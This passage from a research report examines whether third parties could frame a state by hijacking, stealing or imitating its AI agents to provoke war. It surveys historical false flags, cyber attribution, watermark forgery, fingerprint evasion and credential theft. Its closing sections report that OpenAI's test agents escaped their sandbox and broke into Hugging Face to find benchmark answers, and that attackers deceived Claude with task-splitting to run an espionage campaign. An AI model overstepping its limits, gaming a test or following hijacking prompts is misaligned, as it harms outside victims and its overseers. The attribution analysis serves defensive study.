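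Germany's motive is not clear either. Olasz's *Az 1941. júniusi magyar hadba lépés nemzetközi vonatkozásai*, a study of the international side of Hungary's entry into the war, reports that German military leaders openly urged Hungary to join, while German diplomats encouraged it only indirectly. Hitler himself had not asked for Hungarian help. He doubted the quality of the Hungarian army and expected Hungary to demand territory in return. If Germans did carry out the raid, they may have been officers acting without his approval.

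Even if the bombing was a false flag, we can't be sure that it caused the war between Hungary and the Soviet Union. Werth had his general staff draw up plans for such a war in May, and Romania's participation made Hungarian leaders afraid of losing favour in Berlin. The bombing may only have determined when Hungary went to war. It does show that a government whose senior officers want war may blame the first plausible culprit and retaliate within a day.

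### Bombs in Egypt

In the summer of 1954 Israeli military intelligence tried to use a false-flag attack to persuade Britain to keep its troops in the Suez Canal zone. Britain was about to agree to withdraw them, and Israel saw them as a restraint on Egypt. A network of Egyptian Jews working for Israel planted firebombs in a post office in Alexandria and in American libraries in Alexandria and Cairo. The planners hoped that Britain and the United States would blame Egyptian nationalists, communists or the Muslim Brotherhood and conclude that Egypt was too unstable to be left in sole control of the canal.

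The plan lasted three weeks, until 23 July, when a bomb began to burn in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria. The Egyptian police arrested him and then most of the network. A court sentenced two members to death, and two other prisoners killed themselves in custody. Britain signed the withdrawal agreement in October. In Israel the failure became known as the Lavon affair, after the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, who denied giving the order but resigned over it.

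The operation had the three parties of a catalytic scheme, but it aimed to keep British troops in place, which did not require anyone to go to war. It failed in a way that is common for human agents, when the police arrested and questioned one suspect and he led them to others. An instigator that uses a stolen AI agent on rented servers would have fewer people for the police to arrest, though it would still leave payment records and other traces.

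### Mistaken identity in computer networks

In February 1998, the US Department of Defense found that intruders were exploiting flaws in an operating system to take sensitive data from military computers. The attacks were coming through Abu Dhabi, and the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over weapons inspections. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in California and Israel.

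The teenagers had not tried to look Iraqi. They were misidentified because of the timing and one intermediate connection, and a deliberate instigator could have arranged both. But the intruders had only stolen data and no Americans had died, so American leaders could let the investigation continue. If the same intrusion had shut down a military hospital in the middle of the crisis, the leaders would have had more reason to act on the early attribution to Iraq.

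A similar uncertainty followed the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which flooded the country's websites and networks with traffic. Estonians at first blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. As Edwards and colleagues note, an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity was later fined for the attack. Many computers and people were involved, so his conviction does not rule out a role for the Russian government. The case shows how hard it is to trace an attack from the individuals who took part to a government that might have ordered it.

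During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software disrupted the organisers' computer systems, including their website and wireless networks. US officials concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had carried out the attack through North Korean internet addresses to make North Korea look responsible. Baliga and his co-authors point out that North Korea was a convenient suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures and run other cyber operations.

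The attackers had also put false clues in the software. Programs built with Microsoft's tools often contain a hidden header that records which versions of the tools the programmer used. The header in the Olympic malware matched one from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and for a time this looked like strong evidence that Lazarus was responsible. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the header didn't fit the rest of the program and that someone had copied it. By then the *Washington Post* had reported the American assessment, about two weeks after the ceremony. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks.

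Russia had a grievance against the Games because Olympic officials had banned its national team over doping. Russia probably disguised the attack to avoid blame. However, North Korea had sent a delegation to the ceremony and was talking to the South after a year of nuclear tension, so a lasting false accusation could have damaged those talks. There is no public evidence that the GRU wanted this. No government is known to have punished North Korea for the attack.

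Attackers who only want to avoid blame don't have to frame another country. When Russian agencies hacked the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016, they hid behind an invented Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, went unsuspected for over a year because the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. These disguises wouldn't have helped an instigator of catalytic war, because they didn't point to another country.

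One harmless imitation did fool its target. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the DNC told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. According to Baliga and colleagues, the supposed Russians were hackers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party to simulate a Russian attack. The DNC had good reason to expect a real one after 2016, which probably made the imitation more convincing. The confusion ended quickly because the people responsible admitted what they had done, which an instigator would have no reason to do.

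### Taking over another group's operation

The Russian group Turla has gone further than the hackers behind the Olympic attack, who only imitated North Koreans, by taking over tools that other countries' hackers were using. Western governments link Turla to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, rather than to the GRU.

In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency described how Turla had exploited an Iranian hacking group. Turla obtained two of the group's hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, and tried them on computers it had already broken into. It then used them against new victims, many of them in the Middle East. Turla also got into the Iranian group's servers, stole information from them, and used the group's access to victims' machines to plant its own software there. The two agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly did not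 know about this.

In 2017 the British centre published warnings about Neuron and Nautilus as tools that Turla used. It had named the right attacker but misunderstood the tools' origin, and only later concluded that they were probably Iranian. If it had first seen the tools in Iranian hands, it could easily have blamed Iran for Turla's later attacks.

Baliga and his co-authors treat the operation as an effort to hide behind Iran's reputation for cyberattacks. This may be part of the explanation, but Turla also had a more practical reason. The Iranians had already broken into useful networks, and taking over their access took less work than starting again. Even if Turla welcomed the confusion, there is no sign that it wanted anyone to attack Iran.

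Turla later did much the same to hackers in Pakistan. In December 2024 Microsoft reported that Turla, which it calls Secret Blizzard, had been using the infrastructure of Storm-0156, a Pakistan-based espionage group, since late 2022. Turla used Storm-0156's access to put its own software on Afghan government networks. Against India, it mostly worked from the servers where Storm-0156 stored material stolen from Indian military and defence targets. The security company Lumen, which investigated alongside Microsoft, found that by mid-2023 the Russian group had also reached the Pakistani operators' own workstations. Microsoft counted at least six other groups whose tools or infrastructure Turla had used over seven years.

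These two operations are the closest known precedents for capturing an AI agent. In both, the victims' computers really were communicating with the Iranian or Pakistani group's servers, and a defender who traced the connection correctly would still have identified the wrong government. The Pakistani case is especially troubling because India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals with a history of blaming each other for attacks. If Secret Blizzard had used its position to shut down an Indian power station during a border crisis, Indian investigators might have found the tools and servers of a Pakistani group they already knew, and Pakistan's government might have believed that nobody there had given the order.

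But Secret Blizzard was stealing information, so it had strong reason to stay quiet. A destructive attack would have ended the access it had spent months building. The operations show that a skilled state agency can take over another country's hacking operation and keep control of it for a long time. They give no evidence about whether the victim of a destructive attack would be fooled or would retaliate.

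### Claims about captured drones

Russia and Ukraine have both recovered many of each other's drones, some nearly intact, so either could in principle repair one and fly it again. On 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. On 26 September, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, claimed that Ukraine was planning to repair captured Russian drones, arm them and send them against transport hubs in Poland and Romania so that NATO would blame Russia. She attributed the story to Hungarian media. No independent investigator has confirmed it.

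Russia's foreign intelligence service had made a comparable claim in June 2025, saying that Ukraine and Britain were planning to stage a torpedo attack on an American warship in the Baltic and make it look Russian, using Soviet- or Russian-made torpedoes that Ukraine had supplied. It offered no evidence that outsiders could check, and no such attack followed.

Either plan, if real, would have been catalytic in Kahn's sense, because Ukraine would have been trying to start a war between Russia and NATO. Ukraine has an interest in more Western help, but Russia has an interest in making such claims whether or not they are true. If one of its own drones later killed people in Poland, Russia could cite the earlier warning and blame Ukraine. A warning about a false flag is therefore weak evidence that anyone intends one, because the country issuing it may be preparing to deny its own attack.

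An accident in 2022 gives a better idea of how NATO might respond. On 15 November, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, which might have led to retaliation, but Polish leaders waited. Within a day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general had said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Both Russia and Ukraine used the Soviet-designed S-300 system, so the type of missile did not show who had fired it. But NATO had radar and other tracking data, and it faced no threat that forced it to respond within hours.

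### How many cases were catalytic?

Kassa is the only case in the table that could have been a catalytic war. At Gleiwitz and Mainila, the attacker was one of the two countries that went to war. In Egypt, the instigator wanted to influence British policy. The attackers in the cyber cases wanted information or disruption, except for the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise, who probably wanted excitement.

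Whether Kassa counts depends on who sent the aircraft. A Soviet navigation error would make it an accident, and a deliberate Soviet raid would make it an ordinary attack. If Germans carried it out alone to bring Hungary into the war, it was catalytic, but Kahn's usual instigator stays out of the war it starts, whereas Germany was already fighting the Soviet Union and was recruiting an ally. If Hungarian officers helped plan it, the raid was also partly a staged pretext, because some of the people demanding retaliation would have known the evidence was false.

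None of these cases is a confirmed catalytic war, and only one is a possible one. This is some reason to doubt the whole idea, because countries have been able to disguise small attacks for centuries, and many would have liked to see two of their enemies fight. A false flag may rarely persuade a government that doesn't already want a war. Most governments that have suffered an unexplained attack also had time to investigate it, and the attacks that were blamed on the wrong party were mostly too mild to demand an immediate response.

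Whether a deception lasts until the victim retaliates matters more than how long it lasts. The Olympic disguise held for about two weeks without harming anyone it was meant to implicate. At Kassa, the Hungarian government had to believe in Soviet guilt for less than a day. A forgery that experts would see through in a week could still work against a government that retaliates overnight.

### The deceptions nobody has discovered

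Every known false-flag attack failed at least partly, because somebody discovered it. An undiscovered one would be recorded as an attack by the party it framed, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how often false flags succeed.

Suppose there have been 100 false-flag attacks, half clumsy and half skilful, and investigators have exposed 90 percent of the clumsy ones and 20 percent of the skilful ones. The public would know about 45 clumsy attacks and 10 skilful ones, so about 82 percent of the known cases would be clumsy. These numbers are invented, but the public record would overrepresent clumsy attacks whenever they are easier to expose than skilful ones.

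Some of the exposures also depended on luck. We know the details of Gleiwitz mainly because Germany lost the war and Naujocks surrendered to the Allies and told them about the operation. Aptekar could check the Soviet reports on Mainila because Soviet military documents had become available. A government that won its war and remained secretive might have maintained either false account for much longer, at least at home.

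The bias is probably weaker for wars than for minor incidents. Historians study the origins of wars closely, and a catalytic war would have to stay hidden through decades of memoirs, defections and newly opened archives. But historians have studied the Kassa bombing this closely for more than 80 years without firmly establishing who was responsible. A cyberattack may also leave them less evidence, since the attacker can delete the servers and logs it controlled.

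Public reports distort the cyber record in other ways. Governments and security companies choose which attributions to publish. Edwards and colleagues point out that countries have an incentive to overstate how well they can trace attacks, to deter attackers. Outsiders can't easily check these claims when the methods are secret. Many experts doubted the American claim that North Korea had hacked Sony in 2014 until the FBI released more evidence. Successful investigations are also likely to get more publicity than mistaken ones, which makes attribution look more reliable than it is.

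However, a government may see through a deception long before it says so publicly. British and American officials could have known about Turla's use of the Iranian tools well before October 2019, so the date of a public report shows only the latest time the disguise could have failed. A government that recognised an attempt to provoke it might also keep quiet to protect its sources or avoid alarming its public, so some failed attempts at catalytic war could be missing from the record.

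## What evidence ties an attack to an AI agent's owner, and what can a third party fake?

A state that finds an AI agent in its power grid has to work out which model was running and who was directing it, and much of the available evidence helps answer only one of these questions. After the bombing of Kassa, people similarly argued about the type of aircraft used, but even identifying it with certainty would not have revealed who was flying it.

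In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on detecting attack agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) list separate questions that defenders need to answer, including which models and other components an attack used and "under whose authority" the agent was acting. They think defenders currently have poor means of answering either of these.

### From the model to whoever gave the orders

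The fewer people who can use a model, the more its presence in an attack helps identify the attacker. Recognising a widely sold or openly released model rules out few suspects. But if the rival believes that only one military has a model, finding it in an attack looks close to proof that this military was responsible.

Suppose the rival starts with a 20 percent suspicion that the owner is responsible, and that the owner would use this model in 90 percent of its attacks. Investigators then identify the model. These invented figures show how far the suspicion should rise, depending on how likely an attacker other than the owner would be to use the same model or a convincing imitation:

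| Chance that another attacker would appear to use the model | Chance that the owner is guilty |
| --- | --- |
| 30 percent (a popular commercial model) | 43 percent |
| 1 percent (a model that seems exclusive to the owner) | 96 percent |
| 20 percent (a once-exclusive model, after news of a theft) | 53 percent |

An exclusive model is therefore the most useful for framing its owner, as long as nobody knows it was stolen and the rival has seen it before. Investigators can't recognise an agent that the owner has kept completely secret. An exclusive model is probably also the hardest to steal.

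### Style and tactics

Investigators have long grouped attacks by the attackers' habits, such as their choice of tools and the order of their steps. Reused code also helps, and it revealed connections between Stuxnet and two other pieces of malware, Duqu and Flame.

Early research has found some recognisable signatures in attacks by AI agents, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect these to be harder to establish than the signatures of conventional attacks, and to last less time. An agent can write new code for each target and vary its methods as it goes. In 2025 Google's threat analysts documented a program called PROMPTFLUX, which contained an instruction for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. An agent's habits may also change whenever its owner updates the model or the software around it. An instigator would find it harder to copy habits that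 keep changing, but the rival would also have less reason to reject a poor copy.

Style can't reliably separate an attack that the owner ordered from one that used a captured copy, because the same model behaves similarly in both. Style is more useful for detecting imitation, but the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, which produced crude imitations easily, suggest that even this protection is limited. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said that sophisticated false flags used to require a lot of expertise, and that AI can help attackers copy another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure. Tim Chang of Thales replied that AI has also made defenders better at examining traffic, but neither offered data.

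An attack may also involve several models. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, attackers already split their work between providers, partly so that each provider sees only harmless-looking pieces. They cite an experiment in which a combination of two models produced malicious code 43 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the models worked alone. A rival that finds traces of several models could easily give most weight to the one it associates with its enemy.

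### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's output so that a detector can recognise it. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In KGW, a widely studied scheme, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the green ones more likely. The detector uses the same key to count the green tokens.

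If half the tokens are green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A detector with a threshold four standard deviations above average would require at least 129 green tokens. About one in 30,000 ordinary texts of that length should reach this threshold.

The owner normally holds the key, so a rival that suspects the owner may need the owner's help to run the test. Publishing the key would remove that need, but it would also let anyone write text that passes.

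*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that watermarking schemes like KGW act while the model is generating text and leave its weights unchanged. Text generated from stolen weights alone would therefore lack the watermark, and an instigator using those weights or a different model would have to forge it. A hijacked agent would still produce watermarked text, because the owner's software adds the watermark.

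Researchers have worked on forging watermarks since at least 2023, when Sadasivan and colleagues reverse-engineered the KGW watermark's lists. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues showed that an outsider could learn enough about a watermark from a model's answers to imitate it. The same year, Pang and colleagues described a simpler "piggyback" attack. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) summarises it as changing a few words of genuine watermarked text or inserting something harmful. The watermark often survives, so the detector still attributes the altered text to the model. *DualGuard* (2025) proposes a defence using two watermarks that agree on harmless text and diverge on malicious text.

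An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, trained small models on about 10,000 texts from a watermarked model. The small models picked up the watermark's statistical pattern, which the researchers then isolated and applied to another model's writing. With detectors set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent, between 70 and 99 percent of the forgeries passed as text carrying the KGW watermark. Only 10 to 42 percent passed when the team used the 2024 method of Jovanović and colleagues, though they had less incentive to get the best results from a competing method.

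They also attacked SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that works differently from KGW. In creative writing, 84 to 89 percent of the forgeries passed. In book reports, only 6 to 13 percent did, close to the 7 to 9 percent for text with no watermark. Across the experiments, the detectors accepted 6 to 15 percent of unwatermarked text, although they were set to accept 1 percent.

An instigator has to forge the watermark in a text that also says what the instigator wants. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this on six watermarks with five attacking models, requiring each forger to rewrite a given text without losing its meaning. With that requirement, the *DITTO* method succeeded 0.25 to 56 percent of the time. In one pairing of watermark and model, 94 percent of its texts passed the detector but only 56 percent also kept the meaning. The team's own method succeeded 29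 to 62 percent of the time, with only 100 pairs of texts for training and no access to the detector.

The *MarkSec* tests found a similar gap. The detector accepted 98 to 100 percent of the best method's forgeries, but the success rate fell to 47 to 64 percent when the text also had to meet a quality standard. The method also used the victim model's token probabilities, which a provider can withhold.

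Even a 30 percent success rate could be enough for an instigator that can check its forgeries and discard the failures, because it needs only one to succeed. But these experiments used ordinary prose, while an agent breaking into a power grid mostly produces commands and code. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that when one next token is nearly certain, a forger can do little to favour others without making the text less natural. Genuine watermarks face much the same limit, so investigators might find a usable watermark only in longer prose, such as an email meant to trick an employee.

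A third party may not need to forge a commercial model's watermark, because any customer can ask the model for text that carries a genuine one. Detecting the watermark would correctly identify the model but wouldn't show the rival which customer requested the text.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A behavioural fingerprint is a model's distinctive response to a particular input. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called TRAP, in which an odd string of characters added to a prompt draws a preset answer from one model while other models answer at random. The test still works after small changes to the model, so it should identify a stolen copy as easily as the original.

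Developers designed these tests for copyright disputes, in which the suspected copy is usually available to query. The victim of an attack would need to gain access to the agent, perhaps by seizing a server it was running on or luring it into a decoy system. Once the agent had deleted itself or lost its connection, the victim could no longer test it.

A fingerprint match can also be false. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a "false claim attack", in which a dishonest developer claims somebody else's model as its own. The developer creates a fingerprint that independently trained models will also match and registers it with a trusted third party. When another company releases a model, the developer runs the test and presents the match as proof of copying. The early registration date makes the claim look more credible.

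An instigator or a dishonest rival could exploit the same weakness by choosing a test for identifying the owner's agent that many other agents would also pass. Investigators can guard against this by first trying the test on models they know are unrelated.

Some fingerprints are also easy to copy. *iSeal* (2025) warns that anyone who can send a model questions can derive a fingerprint that relies on the model's natural behaviour. An instigator might then be able to train another model to give the same answers. Fingerprints that a developer builds in during training and keeps secret should be harder to forge, but a thief who copies the model's weights also copies these fingerprints.

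A guilty owner would instead want its agent to fail the fingerprint test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that let a model completely escape recognition under most existing schemes. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that an owner is innocent.

### Networks and computers

Internet addresses and server records are evidence about who runs the attacking computers, so they can point more directly to who gave the orders than the model's identity does. They can also expose a careless imitation.

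AI companies use programs called crawlers to collect web pages. A crawler sends its name to each website it visits, but nothing in the request proves that the name is true. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, found requests under six crawler names, belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, coming from the same 824 internet addresses. The impostors copied the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, character for character.

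The rest of the disguise was poor. All four companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the impostors' 824 addresses appeared on those lists. The impostors also looked for files containing passwords and cloud keys, and never requested robots.txt, the file that lists a website's rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other file and never looked for passwords. In 263,849 sessions, the impostors called themselves Google-Extended, a name that no Google crawler uses. GreyNoise did not identify who was behind the requests or find that any website had disclosed secrets.

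Many websites don't make even simple checks of a visitor's identity. According to PPC Land (2026), the security company DataDome visited 698,214 websites while posing as an AI assistant, and 79.7 percent neither blocked nor challenged it. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it benefits from publicising the problem.

DataDome (2026) recorded 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company counted 16.4 million fake requests in the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million in the name of ChatGPT-User, one of OpenAI's agents. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 percent, so most requests under a well-known name are genuine. But a hostile request is more likely to be fake than these rates suggest. For example, hardly any real crawler asks for passwords, so a request for them under a crawler's name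 is very likely to be fake.

Checking addresses works less well for the agent in the power-grid example. A military does not publish a list of the servers it attacks from, and it may rent them under a false name, just as an instigator would, so an unfamiliar address could belong to either. A hijacked agent attacks from its owner's own machines, so every address check wrongly implicates the owner.

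The past use of an address can sometimes connect an attack to an operator, whichever AI model was used. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) links an AI-run campaign of 31 August 2026 to an address that the company had been watching since early July because of other attacks. But the Turla operations against Iranian and Pakistani hackers show that someone else may have started using a server known from earlier attacks.

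### Credentials and the Moltbook exposure

A valid credential shows that whoever presented it had the right secret. It does not show how they got it.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with hospitals, banks and other critical services carry an "agent ID", a lasting identifier that they would present to each service they contact, ideally with cryptographic proof. The ID would come with information about the agent's operator and permitted tasks, which the service could check against a trusted registry. They acknowledge that an ID can't show whether an agent has been hijacked, and that attackers might steal or forge the tokens that carry it.

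In one hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer and then starts asking for old patient records, which its ID does not permit. The insurer blocks the agent and calls the hospital, whose logs show that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. The ID correctly identifies the hospital as the owner throughout. The insurer learns of the hijacking only because the hospital checks its logs and reports honestly, and that kind of cooperation would be much harder between two hostile governments.

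In early 2026, a security lapse at Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and message each other, made it possible to impersonate many agents at once. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found a key in the site's public code within minutes. The key opened the whole database, which contained 1.5 million authentication tokens. Anyone who copied an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent, and even the site's most popular agents were exposed.

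Wiz's researchers changed one post to prove that outsiders could edit posts. They contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and it fixed the last of the problems about three hours later. Wiz does not report that anyone abused the tokens, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so others could have found it too. If one of them had posted a threat through somebody's agent, the post would have carried a valid token, and Moltbook's records would have pointed to the agent's innocent owner.

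Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and a person could post as an agent by sending a simple request. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Fortune (2026) that on the new internet of agents "there is no clear identity." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says weak verification and poor key handling made large-scale impersonation possible.

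A military would presumably protect its keys better than a new social network did, but credentials tend to spread beyond the system that issued them. Wiz found that some Moltbook agents had shared keys for OpenAI's services in private messages that the same flaw exposed. Criminals also look for credentials, and the SANS Internet Storm Center describes scanners that check for AI assistants' credential files along with the usual cloud keys. An impostor who finds such a file can add a genuine credential to an otherwise crude imitation.

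### The owner's records

The owner's logs can show what instructions an agent received and what it then did. They are the best evidence of whether the owner ordered an attack, but the owner controls them.

If an instigator hijacked the agent, its logs may contain the text that redirected it. If the instigator used a stolen copy, the owner may find signs of the theft but has no record of the attack. If the instigator only imitated the agent, there may be no trace in the owner's systems at all. An innocent owner may therefore have no evidence except a log that shows no attack, which a guilty owner could produce by deleting entries. A guilty owner could also plant a malicious prompt in its own logs and claim that its agent was hijacked. Signed records would make such tampering harder.

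A company that runs a model for its customers has its own record of which account sent each instruction. This gives investigators evidence that doesn't come from the suspected government, although the account may be stolen and the rival may not trust the company.

The table sets out what investigators would probably find in each case if the instigator made no extra effort to forge the missing pieces.

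| Evidence | The owner ordered it | Stolen weights | Hijacked running copy | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style and tactics | Match past attacks, unless the owner changed them | Similar, but different tools may show | Match | Rough match |
| Watermark | Present if the owner uses one | Absent, unless it is in the weights | Present if the owner uses one | Absent |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Match, unless the owner disguised it | Match | Match | No match, if the test is sound |
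| Network and computers | The owner's or rented machines | The instigator's or rented machines | The owner's machines | The instigator's or rented machines |
| Credentials | Genuine, or left out for secrecy | Missing | Genuine | Missing or stolen |
| Owner's records | Orders to attack, unless deleted | No attack, perhaps signs of theft | The attack and perhaps the hijacker's text | Nothing |

A hijacked agent could look the same as a guilty owner's in every row except the last, which the rival can't inspect without the owner's help. Suppose investigators match the style, the fingerprint and the credential, and consider each match ten times as likely if the owner is guilty as if it is innocent. One hijacking would produce all three matches, so together they may be worth little more than a single match, which would raise the probability of guilt from 20 percent to 71 percent. Three independent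 matches would raise it to more than 99 percent. An intercepted order from the owner's military would add much more than another such match, because hijacking the agent would not produce it.

### What a captured agent lacks

A thief who has only the weights may lack the agent's tools, credentials and current orders. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that agents running on an attacker's own copy of a model will mostly carry no ID. The stolen copy also misses the owner's later updates, so after a year, investigators who know the owner's agent well might notice that it is an old version.

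The copy may also refuse a task such as shutting down a power grid, because developers train many commercial models to turn down harmful requests. A thief with the weights could retrain it, but extensive retraining might alter the behaviour that the rival is supposed to recognise. A military agent is less likely to refuse, since its owner wanted it to attack networks, though the owner may have restricted it to certain targets.

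Hijacking a running copy avoids most of these gaps because the agent still has its tools and credentials. Attackers did this on a small scale in the s1ngularity attack of 2025, when malicious prompts made the victims' own agents help steal credentials. But a hijacker can do only what the agent's permissions allow, so an agent that manages a company's invoices would be of little use against a power grid. The owner may also notice the hijacking and switch the agent off.

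These gaps won't necessarily expose the instigator. A missing credential would look suspicious in an agent that normally identifies itself to every service it uses. But a military that wanted to attack in secret would remove its own agent's credential, so the rival could take the absence as a sign that the owner was trying to hide.

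## How have investigators traced the AI-agent attacks of 2025 and 2026?

Investigators have traced several attacks by AI agents, but seldom quickly or from the victim's evidence alone. In the two best-documented cases, the company that ran the model held much of the evidence they needed. A government that suspected an AI agent from a hostile country might therefore depend on records held by that country. The known cases were espionage, crime or accidents during testing. Nobody has shown that any of them was an attempt to start a war, and none is publicly known to have led to armed retaliation. They can therefore show how investigators attribute attacks, but not how an angry government would act on the findings.

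### A Chinese operation with an American agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Somebody was using it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and human operators stepped in only a handful of times per intrusion. The attackers got into a few of their targets. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

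Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it, but has published little of its evidence. Anthropic was able to notice the campaign because it provides Claude as a service and could see what its customers were asking the agent to do. It could also connect attacks on organisations that had nothing else in common, whereas each victim could see only the attack on its own network. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had already noticed an intruder or whom they suspected.

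If a victim had worked out that Claude was attacking it, the evidence would have pointed to an American company. Anthropic said that Chinese hackers had tricked its model. A government that distrusted the United States might have rejected this, because an American company covering for its own government could have said the same thing. The hackers probably just wanted a capable agent, and nothing published suggests that they chose Claude to make the United States look responsible.

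Anthropic's records also contained false statements by the attackers, who split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they were carrying out routine security tests. A log of an agent's instructions can therefore mislead investigators, because it records what somebody typed, whether or not it was true. An instigator who hijacked an owner's agent could write instructions that looked like orders from the owner's officers.

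### What Hugging Face knew

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous agent had run the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model the agent used. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used one that anyone can download. It reported the attack to law enforcement and named no suspect. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that people who hear of a cyberattack think of nation states and hacker groups, and "we don't think about a company like OpenAI".

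Hugging Face knew much more about what the attacker had done, and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. A government without such a model ready might lose time when it urgently needed an answer.

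Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The agents had broken into it and used it as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered some of the agents' logs from this base while trying to stop the intrusion. It matched them with its own logs to reconstruct the attack. Some of its best evidence therefore came from a machine that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI owned. A government in the same position might have needed a third country's help to reach that machine, or have had to break into it.

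### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, a service in OpenAI's research network that supplied them with software packages, and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report dates the main break-in to 11–13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, so Hugging Face had no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

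OpenAI did not at first suspect its own involvement in the Hugging Face breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. The account belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It also said its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI publicly admitted its part the next day.

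Hugging Face therefore already had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. It is unclear from the published accounts when it found the hostname or whether anyone there had recognised it. Given more time, it might have identified OpenAI unaided. But the hostname alone would not have ruled out that somebody had planted it to frame OpenAI, or that the same attacker had also broken into OpenAI.

The matching credentials alone did not prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible either. The agents had entered the storage account with a credential already exposed on the internet, so an outsider could have used the account too. OpenAI linked the account's use to its agents by investigating the test run. It also had records of the agents' reasoning and messages, which nobody outside the company could see. It later asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and worked with two independent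 research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. The research groups found that around 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages in a week and that around 700 were involved in the attack.

OpenAI's admission was easy to believe because it could only hurt the company. Schneier asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI for computer crime. On the day OpenAI came forward, Delangue accepted that it had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An innocent owner would have to support a denial with the same kinds of records, and a denial is harder to believe.

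### An owner that did not know

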